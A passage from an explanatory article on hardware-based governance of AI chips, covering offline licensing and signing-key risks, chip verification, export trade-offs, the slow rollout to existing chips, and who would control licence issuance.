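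With offline licensing, unlike the kill switch Reber describes, buyers would know about the mechanism and nobody would need remote access to the chip, because the owner fetches the licences. Its central weakness is the authority's signing key. Somebody who steals the key can issue unlimited licences, and somebody who destroys every copy can permanently disable all the chips that depend on it. For his security blocks, Petrie recommends backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips and a rule that several parties must approve each use of a key. He would also make licences last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection. These measures reduce but do not eliminate the risk Reber describes, which a chip without a lock does not have.

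Buyers also have to trust that the chip contains only the lock the manufacturer has announced. Petrie and colleagues therefore want open-source designs, and suggest that experts from rival countries take sample chips apart to check that they match. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a manufacturer could publish the design of a small guarantee processor without revealing trade secrets. It would be much harder to persuade Nvidia to publish the design of the AI chip itself, which could also contain a backdoor.

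As Newsroom America describes the draft Chip Security Act, none of its options is a kill switch that would stop a chip from working. A ping-based check could still make buyers suspicious, since the Chinese regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 over American talk of tracking.

### Lost sales and older chips

A chip that may stop working if a foreign authority withholds a licence is less attractive than one that always works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the approach depends on a few companies dominating the manufacture of advanced chips. If restrictions encourage other countries to build their own chip industries, the United States will lose the influence it needs to impose such features.

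Supporters reply that chip makers could gain customers in return. CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. Petrie likewise suggests that licensing could let manufacturers sell to buyers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. This offer is attractive where the alternative is no sale, but much less so in countries that can already buy unrestricted chips, unless the government credibly threatens to restrict sales there.

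New features also do not affect chips already in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop mechanisms in the chip, and another four years to get enough new chips into use. If work began in early 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread between 2032 and 2035. Until then, people could keep running models on older chips, since many finished models do not need the newest hardware.

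A firmware update could reach some older chips sooner. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of future purchases or of the warranty, and using attestation to check that owners have installed the update. Those incentives should work on a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but not on the owner of a smuggled chip, who has no warranty and no reason to install an update that could disable the chip.

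### Who issues the licences

Whoever issues the licences could use them for other purposes. When a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, its customers could still use other models. If an authority refused to renew a company's chip licences, however, every program on those chips would stop, including those unrelated to AI. A government could use that power against a foreign rival in a trade dispute, or against a domestic company it disliked. Location locks carry the same risk, because the operator of a landmark server could disable a chip by not responding to it.

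Petrie and colleagues propose several limits on this power. The chip could contact landmark servers anonymously, so that an operator could not single out one owner, and it could accept replies from servers run by different states. Basic permissions could guarantee that small groups of chips, or programs already approved as safe, keep running without a licence. But the authority could not reliably correct a mistake in those permissions, because owners would have little reason to install the correction. Making the permissions more useful to honest owners would also let dishonest owners do more without a licence.

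Several governments could also share the signing power, so that none could disable chips alone. If every government had to approve each renewal, however, any one of them could stop the chips by withholding its signature. A majority rule would avoid that, but a group of allied states could then outvote the rest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of a related scheme in which several parties must sign before a large training run can start. Its open questions include who should hold the keys and what should happen when a signatory does not respond.
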